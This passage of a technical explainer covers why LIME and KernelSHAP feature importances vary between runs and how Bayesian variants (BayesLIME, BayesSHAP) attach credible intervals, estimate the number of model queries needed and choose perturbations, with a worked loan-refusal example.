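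The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases. In the lender's example, the importances must therefore sum to 0.60. The two rows with a single feature give 0.30 and 0.10, which leaves 0.20. Those rows have equal weight, so each feature gets half of the remainder, again giving 0.40 and 0.20. The equal-weight fit with an intercept gave the same numbers only because there are two features. With three or more, the two fits generally differ.

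*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the proof covers only a regression on all possible sets of features. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of these sets. Software also varies in how it handles the infinite weights. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two exact matches to eliminate two unknowns, while *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes the practice of replacing infinity with a large constant such as one million.

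### Why reruns disagree

The most obvious source of variation is the random draw of perturbations. Suppose LIME explains the woman's refusal twice with ten perturbations each, using equal weights, no intercept and no penalty. The first run draws debt alone four times, job history alone once, both together three times and neither twice. It gives debt 0.33 and job history 0.23. The second run draws debt alone once and job history alone four times, with the rest unchanged, and gives debt 0.43 and job history 0.13. The two factors look fairly close in importance in the first run, but debt looks more than three times as important in the second.

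The runs differ because a straight line cannot pass through all the points, and the sample drawn determines which errors affect the fit most. The model's answers add no noise, since it gave the same answer each time it received the same input. If the features did not interact, together they would have added 0.40, and every run would have given exactly 0.30 and 0.10. Explanations therefore vary most between runs where the surrogate fits the model badly.

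Zhao and colleagues ran LIME three times, with 100 perturbations each time, on a photograph that the image network Inception V3 labels "Bernese mountain dog". For each run, they marked the four superpixels that counted most for the label and the four that counted most against it. The three pictures are visibly different. In a separate test on house prices, they repeated each explanation 200 times, and the rankings agreed very poorly below about 200 perturbations.

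More perturbations would help, but the computing time grows in proportion to their number. Most of that time is spent running each one through the model. The computer Zhao and colleagues used could process about 100 perturbations in 20 seconds, so 1,000 would take more than three minutes. The time also depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of an Inception network took about ten minutes.

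Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain one defendant's record from the COMPAS data, first with 100 perturbations and then with 2,000, and got contradictory feature importances (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*). *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Small changes to the input

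Explanations can also change a great deal when the input changes slightly, which is a failure of stability. Slack and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The numerator is the distance between the two explanations, and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs. The measure takes the largest ratio in a small neighbourhood, so a lower value means a more stable method. If two applicants differ by 0.01 on a standardized income scale and their explanations differ by 0.10, the ratio is 10.

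A ratio may be high because the model itself treats the two applicants differently, which is not a flaw in the explanation method. The two explanations may also come from different random draws, in which case the ratio partly measures inconsistency between runs. An analyst can separate the two effects by rerunning the explanation on the same input and measuring how much the explanation changes.

### The width of the neighbourhood

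The kernel width σ determines how far a perturbation can be from the applicant and still affect the fit. Changing it alters the explanation even without randomness. In the lender's example, D² is the number of features switched off, and we fit the line to all four rows with an intercept and no penalty. A very wide kernel gives coefficients of 0.40 for debt and 0.20 for job history. A width of 1 gives 0.45 and 0.25, and a very narrow kernel gives 0.50 and 0.30.

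With the narrow kernel, each feature's number is how much the probability of refusal falls when that feature is removed and the other is kept. The two numbers sum to 0.80, which is more than the two features together add to the probability, because each number includes the whole interaction between them. These numbers suit an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off her debt. The wide kernel's numbers also average in cases with a long job history, which she doesn't have. If a lender reports only the "importance of debt", she can't tell which kind of number it means.

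Zhao and colleagues write that there is no effective way to find the best width. Analysts usually try several and see whether the explanations make sense. They may then choose the explanation that fits what they already believed about the model, which defeats the purpose of testing it.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced much of the inconsistency to LIME's weighting, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to make it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant perturbations would count for little. They considered a picture with 20 superpixels and LIME's default width for images, 0.25. A random perturbation typically switches off about ten superpixels, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With just one superpixel off, the weight is still only about 10⁻⁷. About 2 in 100,000 perturbations have at most one superpixel off, so roughly nine in ten runs with 5,000 perturbations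 would contain none of these.

When the data get almost no weight, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the importances towards zero, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, comparing the 20 highest-ranked superpixels by the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At the default width, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations, which means two runs shared about 11 of their top 20. At small widths, removing the weighting improved agreement and removing the penalty helped a little. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

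### Remedies without Bayesian methods

The easiest way to make repeated runs agree is to fix the random seed, so that the software draws the same perturbations every time. The lender would then get the same numbers on Monday and Tuesday, but they would be no more accurate. In the ten-perturbation example, a fixed seed would have given either 0.33 or 0.43 for debt on every run, and the lender would not have seen that the other value was just as likely.

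DLIME avoids random draws by using existing training cases close to the one it explains. According to Tan and colleagues, the resulting explanation may approximate the model poorly near that case. They also describe a method that uses hypothesis tests to decide how many perturbations a stable explanation needs, but it takes much more computing time.

Averaging several runs reduces the random error. But ten runs of 100 perturbations use as many queries as one run of 1,000, and Slack and colleagues say the approach takes a lot of computation. Averaging also cannot remove an error that every run shares. If the penalty shrinks the importance of debt to 0.25 in each run, the average is also 0.25.

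Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, use the spread between runs to estimate the uncertainty of an explanation. They fit many surrogates to different sets of perturbations, rank the features in each, and report how well the rankings agree. The idea comes from the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data. Each new set of perturbations requires as many model queries as another run, but resampling perturbations that have already been queried requires no more.

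For one photograph divided into eight superpixels, 100 runs of LIME clearly identified the most and least important superpixels but left the order of the other six unclear. A user who saw only one run would have seen a complete ranking. Schulz and colleagues also found that agreement rose when each surrogate was fitted to more perturbations, whereas fitting more surrogates only measured the disagreement more precisely.

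GLIME, a method by Tan and colleagues, changes how the software draws perturbations. One version draws them in proportion to LIME's weights, so every perturbation counts equally in the fit. Another adds a little random noise to the whole image instead of greying out patches. At the default width, both versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations, while LIME had failed to do so with 2,000.

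The result for the version that keeps LIME's weights needs some caution, since reruns could agree simply because every run fitted the same uninformative data. By Tan and colleagues' formula, at a width of 0.25 this version switches off a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. Almost all of a few hundred perturbations would be exact copies of the original photograph, which carry no information about any part of it. Tan and colleagues' mathematical guarantee supports this concern, because the number of perturbations it requires grows with e^(4/σ²), which is about 10²⁸ at this width.

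The version with added noise avoids this problem but measures a different effect. For a loan, it would describe how the refusal probability responds to slightly more or less debt, while LIME describes how that probability changes when high debt is absent. Users must still choose how much noise to add, and Tan and colleagues found that the best amount depends on the size of the neighbourhood they want explained.

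*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) provides a way to calculate a margin of error for KernelSHAP's estimates. While the main calculation runs, the software computes several independent estimates from small samples and measures their spread. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so this spread can be used to predict the final estimate's. If estimates from 100 samples have a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimate from 2,500 should have one of 0.01, and a 95% confidence interval would be the estimate plus or minus about 0.02. The software can stop when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest importance scores.

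Covert and Lee could prove this rate only for a modified version of KernelSHAP whose estimates are correct on average, though they observed it in experiments with the standard version. They still recommend the standard version because its average error was negligible and its estimates varied much less. On German credit data, for example, the modified version needed more than 1,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

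They also found that pairing every perturbation with its opposite reduces the variation with little extra computation. If a perturbation has only the high debt, its partner has everything except the high debt. In the lender's example, a KernelSHAP run that drew debt alone four times and job history alone once would give debt 0.34 and job history 0.26. Pairing forces equal numbers of each and gives exactly 0.40 and 0.20. Across four datasets, pairing cut the samples needed by an average factor of nine, ranging from 2.5 on breast cancer data to nearly 14 on German credit.

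*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, also corrects for uneven draws. It weights each distinct set of features based on the Shapley kernel and the set's chance of appearing in the sample at least once, regardless of how many times it actually appeared. The lopsided run would therefore also give 0.40 and 0.20.

Covert and Lee's intervals measure only sampling error. With enough queries, the intervals shrink around the exact Shapley values for whatever definition of a missing feature the software uses, even if that definition suits the decision poorly. Covert and Lee thought similar methods might work for LIME but left them to later research. The Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP get their intervals from the regression itself, without repeated runs.

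## How does the Bayesian approach attach an uncertainty to each feature's importance?

Slack and colleagues replaced the line fit in LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian regression and called the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both draw perturbations and query the black box as the original methods do, and differ only in the final calculation. BayesLIME adds a margin of error to the importance of 0.25 that LIME reports for high debt. It also separately measures how poorly a straight line fits the model around this applicant.

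The prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst assumes about the features' importances before querying the model. Combining it with the model's answers gives the posterior, a distribution that describes what the analyst should believe afterwards. The posterior gives each feature a 95% credible interval, a range that contains its unknown importance with 95% probability if the prior and the assumed statistical model are right.

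### The assumed model

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP assume that the black box behaves like a straight line plus an error:

y = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

As in LIME's formula, φ is the list of importances and y is the black box's output, here for a perturbation z. The error ε is the gap between the output and the line. N(0, σ²/π(z)) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance σ²/π(z). The unknown σ² sets the general size of the errors, and π(z) is the perturbation's kernel weight.

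Dividing the error variance σ² by π(z) builds LIME's weighting into the probability model. A perturbation with a weight of 1 has an error variance of σ², while one with a weight of 0.25 has a variance of 4σ², so its typical distance from the fitted line is twice as large. Perturbations far from the applicant have larger error variances and therefore influence the fit less.

In most regressions, ε stands for noise, such as the error of a measuring instrument. The black boxes here add no noise, so ε is entirely the black box's departure from a straight line, which in the lender's example comes from the interaction. BayesLIME treats these departures as if they were random draws from a bell curve, and its intervals depend on that assumption.

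### The priors

The model has two unknowns, φ and σ², and each needs a prior:

φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ Scaled-Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

In the first line, the vertical bar means "given". Under this prior, each importance is probably close to zero for a given σ², with a spread about as large as that of the errors. The identity matrix I gives every importance the same spread and makes the importances independent. Because the spread is tied to σ², switching the outputs from fractions to percentages multiplies every importance by 100 and changes nothing else. BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, can centre the prior on what an analyst already knows about each feature instead of on zero.

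The scaled inverse chi-squared distribution in the second line is a standard prior for an unknown variance. It has the same effect as n₀ imaginary earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² close to zero, which makes this prior "uninformative", so the data almost entirely determine σ². The prior on φ still pulls every importance towards zero.

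Both priors are conjugate, so the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, with updated parameters, and can be calculated with a formula. The formulas go back to Andrew Moore's *Locally Weighted Bayesian Regression* (1995), two decades before LIME.

### From the priors to an interval

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed answers. For any fixed σ², the part of the product that involves the importances is

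exp{ −(1/2σ²) · [ Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − φ·zᵢ)² + ‖φ‖² ] }

The expression in square brackets is LIME's own loss function with the penalty λ set to 1. The weighted squared errors come from the assumed model and the penalty comes from the prior on φ. The product is largest where the bracket is smallest, so the most probable importances are the ones LIME would have reported. Expanding the squares shows that the whole expression is a normal distribution:

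φ | σ², data ~ N(φ̂, σ²V)

V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = V ZᵀWy

Z, W and y have the same meaning as in LIME's formula. The matrix V has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries, multiplied by σ², give the variance of each feature's importance, and its other entries describe how the errors in each pair of importances are related. V depends on the perturbations and their weights but not on the black box's outputs. Each further perturbation adds to ZᵀWZ, which makes V smaller.

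The posterior for σ² is another scaled inverse chi-squared distribution:

σ² | data ~ Scaled-Inv-χ²( n₀ + N, (n₀σ₀² + Ns²)/(n₀ + N) )

s² = (1/N) · [ Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − φ̂·zᵢ)² + ‖φ̂‖² ]

N is the number of perturbations, and s² is the lowest value LIME's loss can reach, divided by N. The second parameter in the posterior is an average of the prior guess σ₀² and the observed s², weighted by the n₀ imaginary observations and the N real ones. When n₀ is close to zero, this average is close to s².

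The distribution of φ above still depends on σ², which nobody knows. Averaging over all the values σ² might have gives each importance a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The 95% interval for feature j is then

φ̂ⱼ ± t · √(Vⱼⱼ s²)

The multiplier t is 2.78 with four perturbations and 1.97 with 400. It is larger for small samples because they leave more uncertainty about σ².

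Software can also estimate the interval by simulation. tint, a Python library that includes a version of BayesLIME's regression, draws a value of σ² from its posterior and uses it to draw a set of importances. It repeats both steps, by default as many times as there were perturbations, and reports the distance from φ̂ within which 95% of the draws fall. With 100 perturbations, about five extreme draws determine where the interval ends, so the margin of error varies between runs even with the same perturbations, which doesn't happen with the formula.

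### Why the importances stay the same

Slack and colleagues state that with the same kernel, the posterior mean equals the importances that LIME or KernelSHAP would report. For LIME, this follows from the bracket above if λ = 1. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME uses this value by default because its regression software does. A lender could therefore switch from LIME to BayesLIME, keep the importances it had already reported, and add intervals to them.

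The match with KernelSHAP is only approximate. Lundberg and Lee's proof that the regression returns Shapley values requires a penalty of zero, but the "+ I" in V adds a penalty of 1. The difference shrinks as the number of perturbations grows. The tint implementation also adds an intercept to the formulas above and lets the user drop the identity matrix from V.

Researchers disagree about how much the penalty matters, but their results are compatible. The penalty has little effect when the total weight of the perturbations is large compared with it, and a narrow kernel can make that weight tiny. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that when the black box is linear, LIME recovers its coefficients in the limit of many perturbations despite the penalty, because λ stays at 1 as the number of perturbations grows. *What does LIME really see in images?* treats λ as zero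 at LIME's default of 1,000 perturbations per image. *OptiLIME* (2020) argues that the penalty is unnecessary and can be harmful, and shows that it badly distorts the coefficients when the kernel is narrow.

BayesLIME has the same weakness, and its intervals don't reveal it. Suppose each of the lender's four rows enters the fit once, with a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. The importance of high debt comes out as 0.009, with a 95% interval of ±0.09. The unpenalised fit gives 0.367, far outside that range. With full weights the interval would have been ±0.31, so it has narrowed even though the fit has less information. This is because the prior allows importances about as large as σ, and small weights lower the estimate of σ. An analyst who uses a narrow kernel should check the total weight before trusting the intervals.

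### The lender's example

The table applies the formulas to the woman with high debt and a short job history, with every weight set to 1 and an uninformative prior on σ². The software queries each of the four possible inputs once in the first column and 100 times in the second.

| | Each input once (N = 4) | Each input 100 times (N = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of high debt | 0.25 | 0.365 |
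| Importance of short job history | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| s² | 0.0325 | 0.0037 |
| Diagonal entries of V | 0.375 | 0.0066 |
| 95% interval on each importance | ±0.31 | ±0.010 |

With one query each, the line predicts 0, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.40, while the model gave 0, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The squared errors sum to 0.045 and the squared importances to 0.085. Dividing their total, 0.13, by four gives s² = 0.0325. Almost two thirds of that comes from the prior on φ, so with so few answers, the prior contributes more to the width of the interval than the errors do.

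High debt has an interval from −0.06 to 0.56, and short job history has one from −0.16 to 0.46, so the analyst cannot rule out that either factor counted in the applicant's favour. To rank the two, she needs the interval for their difference, which is 0.10 ± 0.50. The variance of that difference includes the off-diagonal entry of V, which is −0.125. The method puts the probability that debt matters more at about 70%, so a notice naming debt as the main reason would have roughly a 30% chance of being wrong. LIME would have reported only the estimates, 0.25 and 0.15, with no measure of uncertainty.

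With 100 queries each, the difference is 0.198 ± 0.017, and the ranking is no longer in doubt.

This improvement is odd, however, because the black box always returns the same output for the same input. The analyst has learned all she can about these two features after the first four queries, and the other 396 add nothing. The regression still counts them as evidence because it treats the differences between the line and the black box's outputs as noise, which repetition would average out. Real explanations have many more features and rarely involve so many repeats. In those cases, the interval is more sensibly read as an estimate of where the importance would settle if the software kept drawing perturbations in the same way.

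### The error term

BayesLIME also gives a distribution for ε itself, the gap between the black box and the line. With an uninformative prior, this is a t distribution with N degrees of freedom, centred on zero, with scale s. In the lender's example, 95% of the distribution lies within ±0.50 after four queries and within ±0.12 after 400.

Further queries would barely reduce the second figure, which levels off at about ±0.11. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, as the number of perturbations grows, the interval on each importance shrinks to zero, but the spread of the error term settles at the local error of the best straight line. In this example, that spread would also shrink to zero only if the two features did not interact.

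A user can therefore distinguish two problems. Wide intervals on the importances mean that the software has made too few queries, and more will help. If the intervals are narrow but the error term remains large, the software has found the best line, but that line describes the model poorly. In that case, the loan officer knows that debt has an importance of 0.365 to within a hundredth. He also knows that adding up the importances can misstate this applicant's refusal probability by about a tenth, and that more queries won't reduce that error. He would need a different kind of explanation, perhaps one with a term for the interaction.

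Slack and colleagues summarize the error term with a single quality score, P(ε = 0), which is the height of the error's distribution at zero. The score can be larger than 1 because it is a density, not a probability. A narrow distribution is tall in the middle, so a high score means that the line fits closely. In the lender's example, the score is 2.1 after four queries and 6.5 after 400, and repeating the same four queries can never raise it above about 6.9.

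The score, P(ε = 0), has no absolute meaning because it depends on the output scale and the kernel. If the lender expressed refusal probabilities in percentages, the 6.5 would become 0.065 with no change in the fit. With many perturbations, cutting every kernel weight from 1 to 0.25 leaves the line where it was but halves s, which doubles the score. The score is useful for comparing explanations that share an output scale and a kernel, such as those produced by two ways of choosing perturbations for the same photograph, and Slack and colleagues use it this way. A lender could not set one fixed pass mark for every model it runs.

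### Whether the intervals hold what they promise

Slack and colleagues tested the coverage of their 95% intervals, meaning how often the intervals contain the right value. They computed the intervals from 100 perturbations and checked them against the importances from a fit on 10,000 perturbations. They used the COMPAS and German credit data and images, including handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from ImageNet.

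Coverage for BayesSHAP ranged from 87.9% to 98.4% in the paper's table of results, though the text gives a narrower range that leaves out the 87.9%. At 87.9% coverage, about 12 intervals in 100 miss the true value, more than twice the 5 in 100 expected of a 95% interval. For an explanation with 20 features, that means two or three wrong intervals where a user would expect one. At 98.4%, the intervals were somewhat wider than they needed to be. Most of these results are respectable for a method that needs only a single run, but a 95% BayesSHAP interval is best read as one that contains the true value roughly nine times in ten or better.

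The test also uses the fit on 10,000 perturbations as the correct value, although that fit has the same kernel, the same way of switching features off and the same linear form as the fit on 100. Good coverage therefore shows that the smaller fit can predict the result of the larger one. If the larger fit is unfaithful to the model, the intervals will surround an unfaithful value, and this test cannot detect the problem.

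Slack and colleagues repeated the test for BayesLIME on images of the digit 4, using 25 combinations of n₀ and σ₀² to vary the prior on σ². When n₀ was 0.00001, coverage stayed between 95.7% and 96.6% for every σ₀². But with σ₀² at 0.00001, raising n₀ from 0.00001 to 100 lowered coverage from 95.7% to 72.2%. That change amounts to adding 100 imaginary observations that the line fits almost perfectly. Nine other combinations had a coverage of 100%, a sign that their intervals were too wide to be informative. Slack and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of prior, which is too generous given these results.

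In the lender's example, a single imaginary observation with a squared error of 1 would widen the interval from ±0.31 to ±0.75 after four queries, but only from ±0.010 to ±0.013 after 400. The uninformative setting is a sound default, and analysts should have a reason for departing from it.

Slack and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test whether wider intervals reflect real difficulty. In one, they ran LIME 1,000 times on a straight surface and on a wavy one, with either 25 or 250 perturbations, and ran BayesLIME once in each setting. LIME's explanations varied most on less linear surfaces and with fewer perturbations. BayesLIME's intervals were widest for the wavy surface with 25 perturbations, so a single run showed the uncertainty that LIME shows only over many runs.

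In the other experiment, the correct answer was known. Slack and colleagues built a function of two variables, x and y, that follows a different linear formula in each quarter of the plane. Where both variables are positive, for example, it equals 0.3x + 0.2y, so the correct importances are 0.3 and 0.2. BayesLIME's estimates were closer to the true coefficients when its intervals were narrower. This is better evidence than agreement with a longer run, because the true coefficients don't come from the method being tested. However, the function suits the method because it is exactly linear everywhere except at the borders between the quarters. The experiment also compared the intervals' widths with the estimates' errors but didn't count how often the intervals contained the true coefficients.

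Slack and colleagues didn't compare their intervals with those of any other method because, they said, no baseline existed. That was fair when they released the first version of their paper in August 2020. But by the final version, in November 2021, Covert and Lee had published confidence intervals for KernelSHAP that don't assume the linear model's errors behave like noise. Comparing these with BayesSHAP's intervals on the same queries would have shown whether the Bayesian formula loses accuracy by making that assumption.

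### The masked-digit study

Slack and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. They took images of handwritten digits, covered the parts that LIME or BayesLIME had ranked as most important, and asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to guess the digit. Covering the parts that matter should make a digit harder to recognise, so more wrong guesses suggest a better explanation. Participants guessed wrong 25.7% of the time when the covered parts came from LIME's rankings and 30.7% of the time when they came from BayesLIME's.

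The difference is five extra mistakes per hundred guesses, and its cause is unclear. Given the same perturbations and kernel, the two methods produce the same importances and would have covered the same parts of each image. Any real advantage must therefore come from the choice or number of perturbations, and the rest of the difference may be chance.

Human guesses are also an indirect measure of faithfulness, because they depend on which strokes people need to read a digit. Suppose a network had learned to recognise a 4 from a stray mark in the corner of the image. A faithful explanation would highlight the mark, but it would do badly in this study because people could still read the 4 with the mark covered. An explanation that wrongly highlighted the strokes of the 4 would do well. Covering the same parts and running the network on the image again would have been a more direct test.

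The participants only had to name a digit, so the task did not involve the credible intervals either. It provides no evidence on whether a loan officer or a doctor would make better use of an explanation with a margin of error.

### Earlier Bayesian surrogates

BayesLIME was not the first Bayesian surrogate for a black box. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, wanted to describe a whole neural network and not only one decision at a time. Their surrogate is a mixture of many linear regressions:

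y | x ~ Σⱼ πⱼ N(x·βⱼ, σⱼ²)

Each regression j has its own coefficients βⱼ and error variance σⱼ², and πⱼ is the share of cases it accounts for, not the proximity kernel. To explain a decision, the software finds the regression that best fits that case and uses its coefficients. Many cases can share one regression, so a limited set of regressions summarises the network's overall behaviour. A Dirichlet process prior lets the data determine how many regressions are used, up to a set maximum.

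Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a regression has difficulty separating their contributions. Guo and colleagues therefore gave the coefficients priors that act like elastic nets, which combine the ridge and Lasso penalties and tend to keep or drop correlated features together. *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (2017) had already used the same kind of mixture for the same reason.

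Guo and colleagues used Bayesian methods to make the surrogate flexible enough to imitate a complicated network, and presented the results as heat maps of important pixels. BayesLIME instead keeps LIME's linear surrogate and uses the posterior to measure how uncertain its coefficients are.

The mixture also takes much longer to fit. Its posterior has no closed formula, so the software must approximate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that takes many small random steps through the possible parameter values. Slack and colleagues restricted the mixture to a single regression, which makes it much like BayesLIME, and timed it against their own methods on an ImageNet photograph. The simulation took 139.2 seconds to explain one prediction, compared with 20.3 seconds for BayesLIME and 21.1 for BayesSHAP.

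## How many model queries does a reliable explanation need, and which ones?

BayesLIME's intervals narrow as the software makes more queries. Slack and colleagues used this relationship to let a user choose how narrow an interval should be and calculate how many queries it will take. The software first makes a small number of seed queries to measure how well a straight line fits the black box around the case. From these it estimates how many more queries it needs, which they call perturbations-to-go. They also proposed a way to choose the extra queries so that fewer would be enough.

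### Deriving perturbations-to-go

With a few hundred perturbations, the 95% margin of error on feature j is about 1.96 · √(Vⱼⱼs²). The seed queries supply s². Vⱼⱼ depends on perturbations that the software has yet to draw, but one can predict it by assuming that each feature is present in a perturbation with probability one half. Among N perturbations, each feature then appears about N/2 times and each pair appears together about N/4 times. If π̄ is the average proximity weight, this gives

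ZᵀWZ ≈ (Nπ̄/4) · (I + J)

where J is a matrix of ones. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting matrices of this form, turns this into

Vⱼⱼ ≈ 4/(Nπ̄) · d/(d + 1)

for d features. The last fraction is close to 1 when there are many features, and dropping it leaves 4/(Nπ̄). The 4 is the reciprocal of ½ × ½, the variance of a feature that is present half the time. If each feature were present 90% of the time, the variance would be 0.09 and the factor about 11, because the software would seldom see what happens when a feature is missing.

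Setting the margin of error equal to a target W, solving for N and subtracting the S seed queries gives the number still to make:

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/c)²] − S

Here c is the normal multiplier for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95%. Suppose 200 seed queries give s² = 0.01 and an average proximity of 0.5.

| W at 95% confidence | Total queries | Further queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 192 | None |
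| 0.02 | 768 | 568 |
| 0.01 | 3,073 | 2,873 |

Halving W takes four times as many queries in total. Lowering the confidence to 90% changes the total much less. For W = 0.02, it reduces the number of further queries needed from 568 to 341.

Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, both in the theorem and in the appendix that derives it, but the printed formula sets W equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is only half the width. An analyst who wants a full width of 0.02 must therefore enter 0.01, and needs 2,873 further queries rather than 568. *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (Slack, 2022) gives the example of an image that needs 7,634 perturbations for a 95% interval with a width of 0.01. If that number comes from the printed formula, the interval would be 0.02 wide, and halving it would take about 30,000 perturbations.

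The formula also assumes that a perturbation's weight does not depend on which features are present. LIME's kernel breaks this assumption by giving more weight to perturbations with most features in place. If the squared distance is the number of features switched off, a kernel width of 1 raises the factor from 4 to about 5. A width of 0.5 raises it to about 57, so the formula would understate the total by a factor of 14. The formula is safest with wide kernels, but an analyst should recheck the interval after the extra queries whatever the width, because the seed estimate of s² has its own error, roughly 10% with 200 seeds even if the regression's assumptions hold.

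The number of useful queries also has a limit. Ten features that are each either present or absent allow only 1,024 perturbations. Once the software has queried them all, it can calculate the best line exactly, even if the formula gives a larger number.

### How much the need varies

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4, with 200 seed queries for each and six levels of certainty. The intervals were close to the size they had asked for. Some images needed no more than about 200 queries, while the most demanding needed between 5,000 and 20,000, depending on the level of certainty.

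These images all show the same digit and were classified by the same network, so a fixed budget such as LIME's default of 1,000 perturbations per image will be larger than necessary for some cases and far too small for others. Zhao and colleagues reported that 100 queries to their image network took 20 seconds. At that speed, 20,000 queries would take more than an hour.

The formula gives the highest query count where s² is largest, which is where a straight line describes the black box worst. Before running that many queries, an analyst should check the error term, which the same seed queries provide, because the line may fit too poorly to be worth measuring precisely.

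### Focused sampling

Random sampling can spend queries on perturbations that teach the regression little. Focused sampling, the selection method Slack and colleagues propose, works as follows.

1. The software queries the seed perturbations and fits the Bayesian regression.
2. It draws a large pool of candidate perturbations but does not send them to the black box.
3. For each candidate z, it calculates the predictive variance, which measures how unsure the regression is about the black box's answer: (1 + zᵀVz) · s² · ν/(ν − 2). Here ν is the number of queries so far plus n₀, the prior's imaginary observations.
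4. It turns the variances into selection probabilities with a softmax, making each probability proportional to exp(variance/τ). A low "temperature" τ concentrates the choice on the most uncertain candidates, while a high one makes it nearly random.
5. It draws a batch of candidates with these probabilities, queries the black box on them and refits the regression.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used its budget.

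In the lender's example, after one query for each of the four inputs, the predictive variance is 0.065 with neither factor present, 0.089 with either one alone and 0.098 with both. With τ = 0.01, the next query has a 52% chance of using both factors, 23% for each factor alone and 2% for neither. With τ = 0.1, the chances range only from 20% to 28%. The input with neither factor is the least likely to be chosen because the fitted line must give zero there whatever the importances are, so querying it gives no information about them.

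The black box's answers enter this calculation only through s², which multiplies every candidate's variance equally, so they can make the choice more or less concentrated but cannot change the candidates' ranking. Focused sampling therefore favors feature combinations that earlier perturbations covered poorly. It does not target unexpected behavior in the black box, such as the interaction between debt and job history.

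On ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation's quality score, P(ε = 0), settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling. That is about 80% fewer queries, but the score only summarises the fit in a single number. In an appendix, Slack and colleagues check whether focused sampling biases the importances themselves. Reducing the summed error in the importances to 0.1 took about 300 queries with focused sampling and 450 with random sampling. That is a third fewer, which is the better guide for anyone who needs the importances.

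The perturbations-to-go formula is also poorly suited to focused sampling, because it assumes random draws with each feature present half the time, and focused sampling by design draws perturbations differently.

### Where the 53% gain comes from

Slack and colleagues compared the stability of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with that of LIME and KernelSHAP on 40 test cases, using the default numbers of queries. They measured stability by the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. The Bayesian methods were 53% more stable on average, though BayesSHAP showed no such improvement on the German credit data.

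Focused sampling must account for most or all of BayesLIME's gain in stability over LIME. The Bayesian runs used it and the ordinary runs did not, and given the same perturbations, BayesLIME reports the same importances as LIME, with an interval added to each. Slack also lists improved stability as a benefit of focused sampling. For BayesSHAP, the ridge penalty may contribute a little, since KernelSHAP has none and shrinking every importance also shrinks the differences between explanations.

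The experiment did not include LIME with focused sampling or BayesLIME with random sampling, either of which would have shown how much the sampling contributes. Later tests by a different group suggest that it contributes less than 53%. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* reports only a "modest increase" over LIME in the same kind of stability, on five datasets. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) measured agreement between reruns and found almost none of the gain on tabular data. Both papers promote a competing method, so neither is a neutral replication.

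Choosing perturbations by their zᵀVz should improve only slightly on random sampling when each feature is either present or absent. After many random perturbations, zᵀVz is largest for candidates with about half their features present, and random sampling mostly draws these anyway.

### EAGLE

The competing method is EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations). Chugh and colleagues object that focused sampling scores candidate perturbations without accounting for their distance from the applicant. It may therefore choose a distant one, which gets a low weight in the fit and changes it very little.

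EAGLE instead estimates how much each candidate would reduce the uncertainty about the importances. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal distribution is half the logarithm of the determinant of the variance matrix, plus a constant. The determinant grows with the volume of the region where the importances probably lie. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the entropy expected after the query.

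Adding a perturbation z changes V⁻¹ to V⁻¹ + π(z)zzᵀ. A standard result, the matrix determinant lemma, says that this multiplies the determinant of V⁻¹ by 1 + π(z)zᵀVz, so the gain is

½ · log(1 + π(z) · zᵀVz)

Because a logarithm increases with its argument, the candidate with the largest gain is the one with the largest π(z) · zᵀVz, which is its proximity multiplied by the regression's current uncertainty about the line at that point. Focused sampling uses zᵀVz without the proximity.

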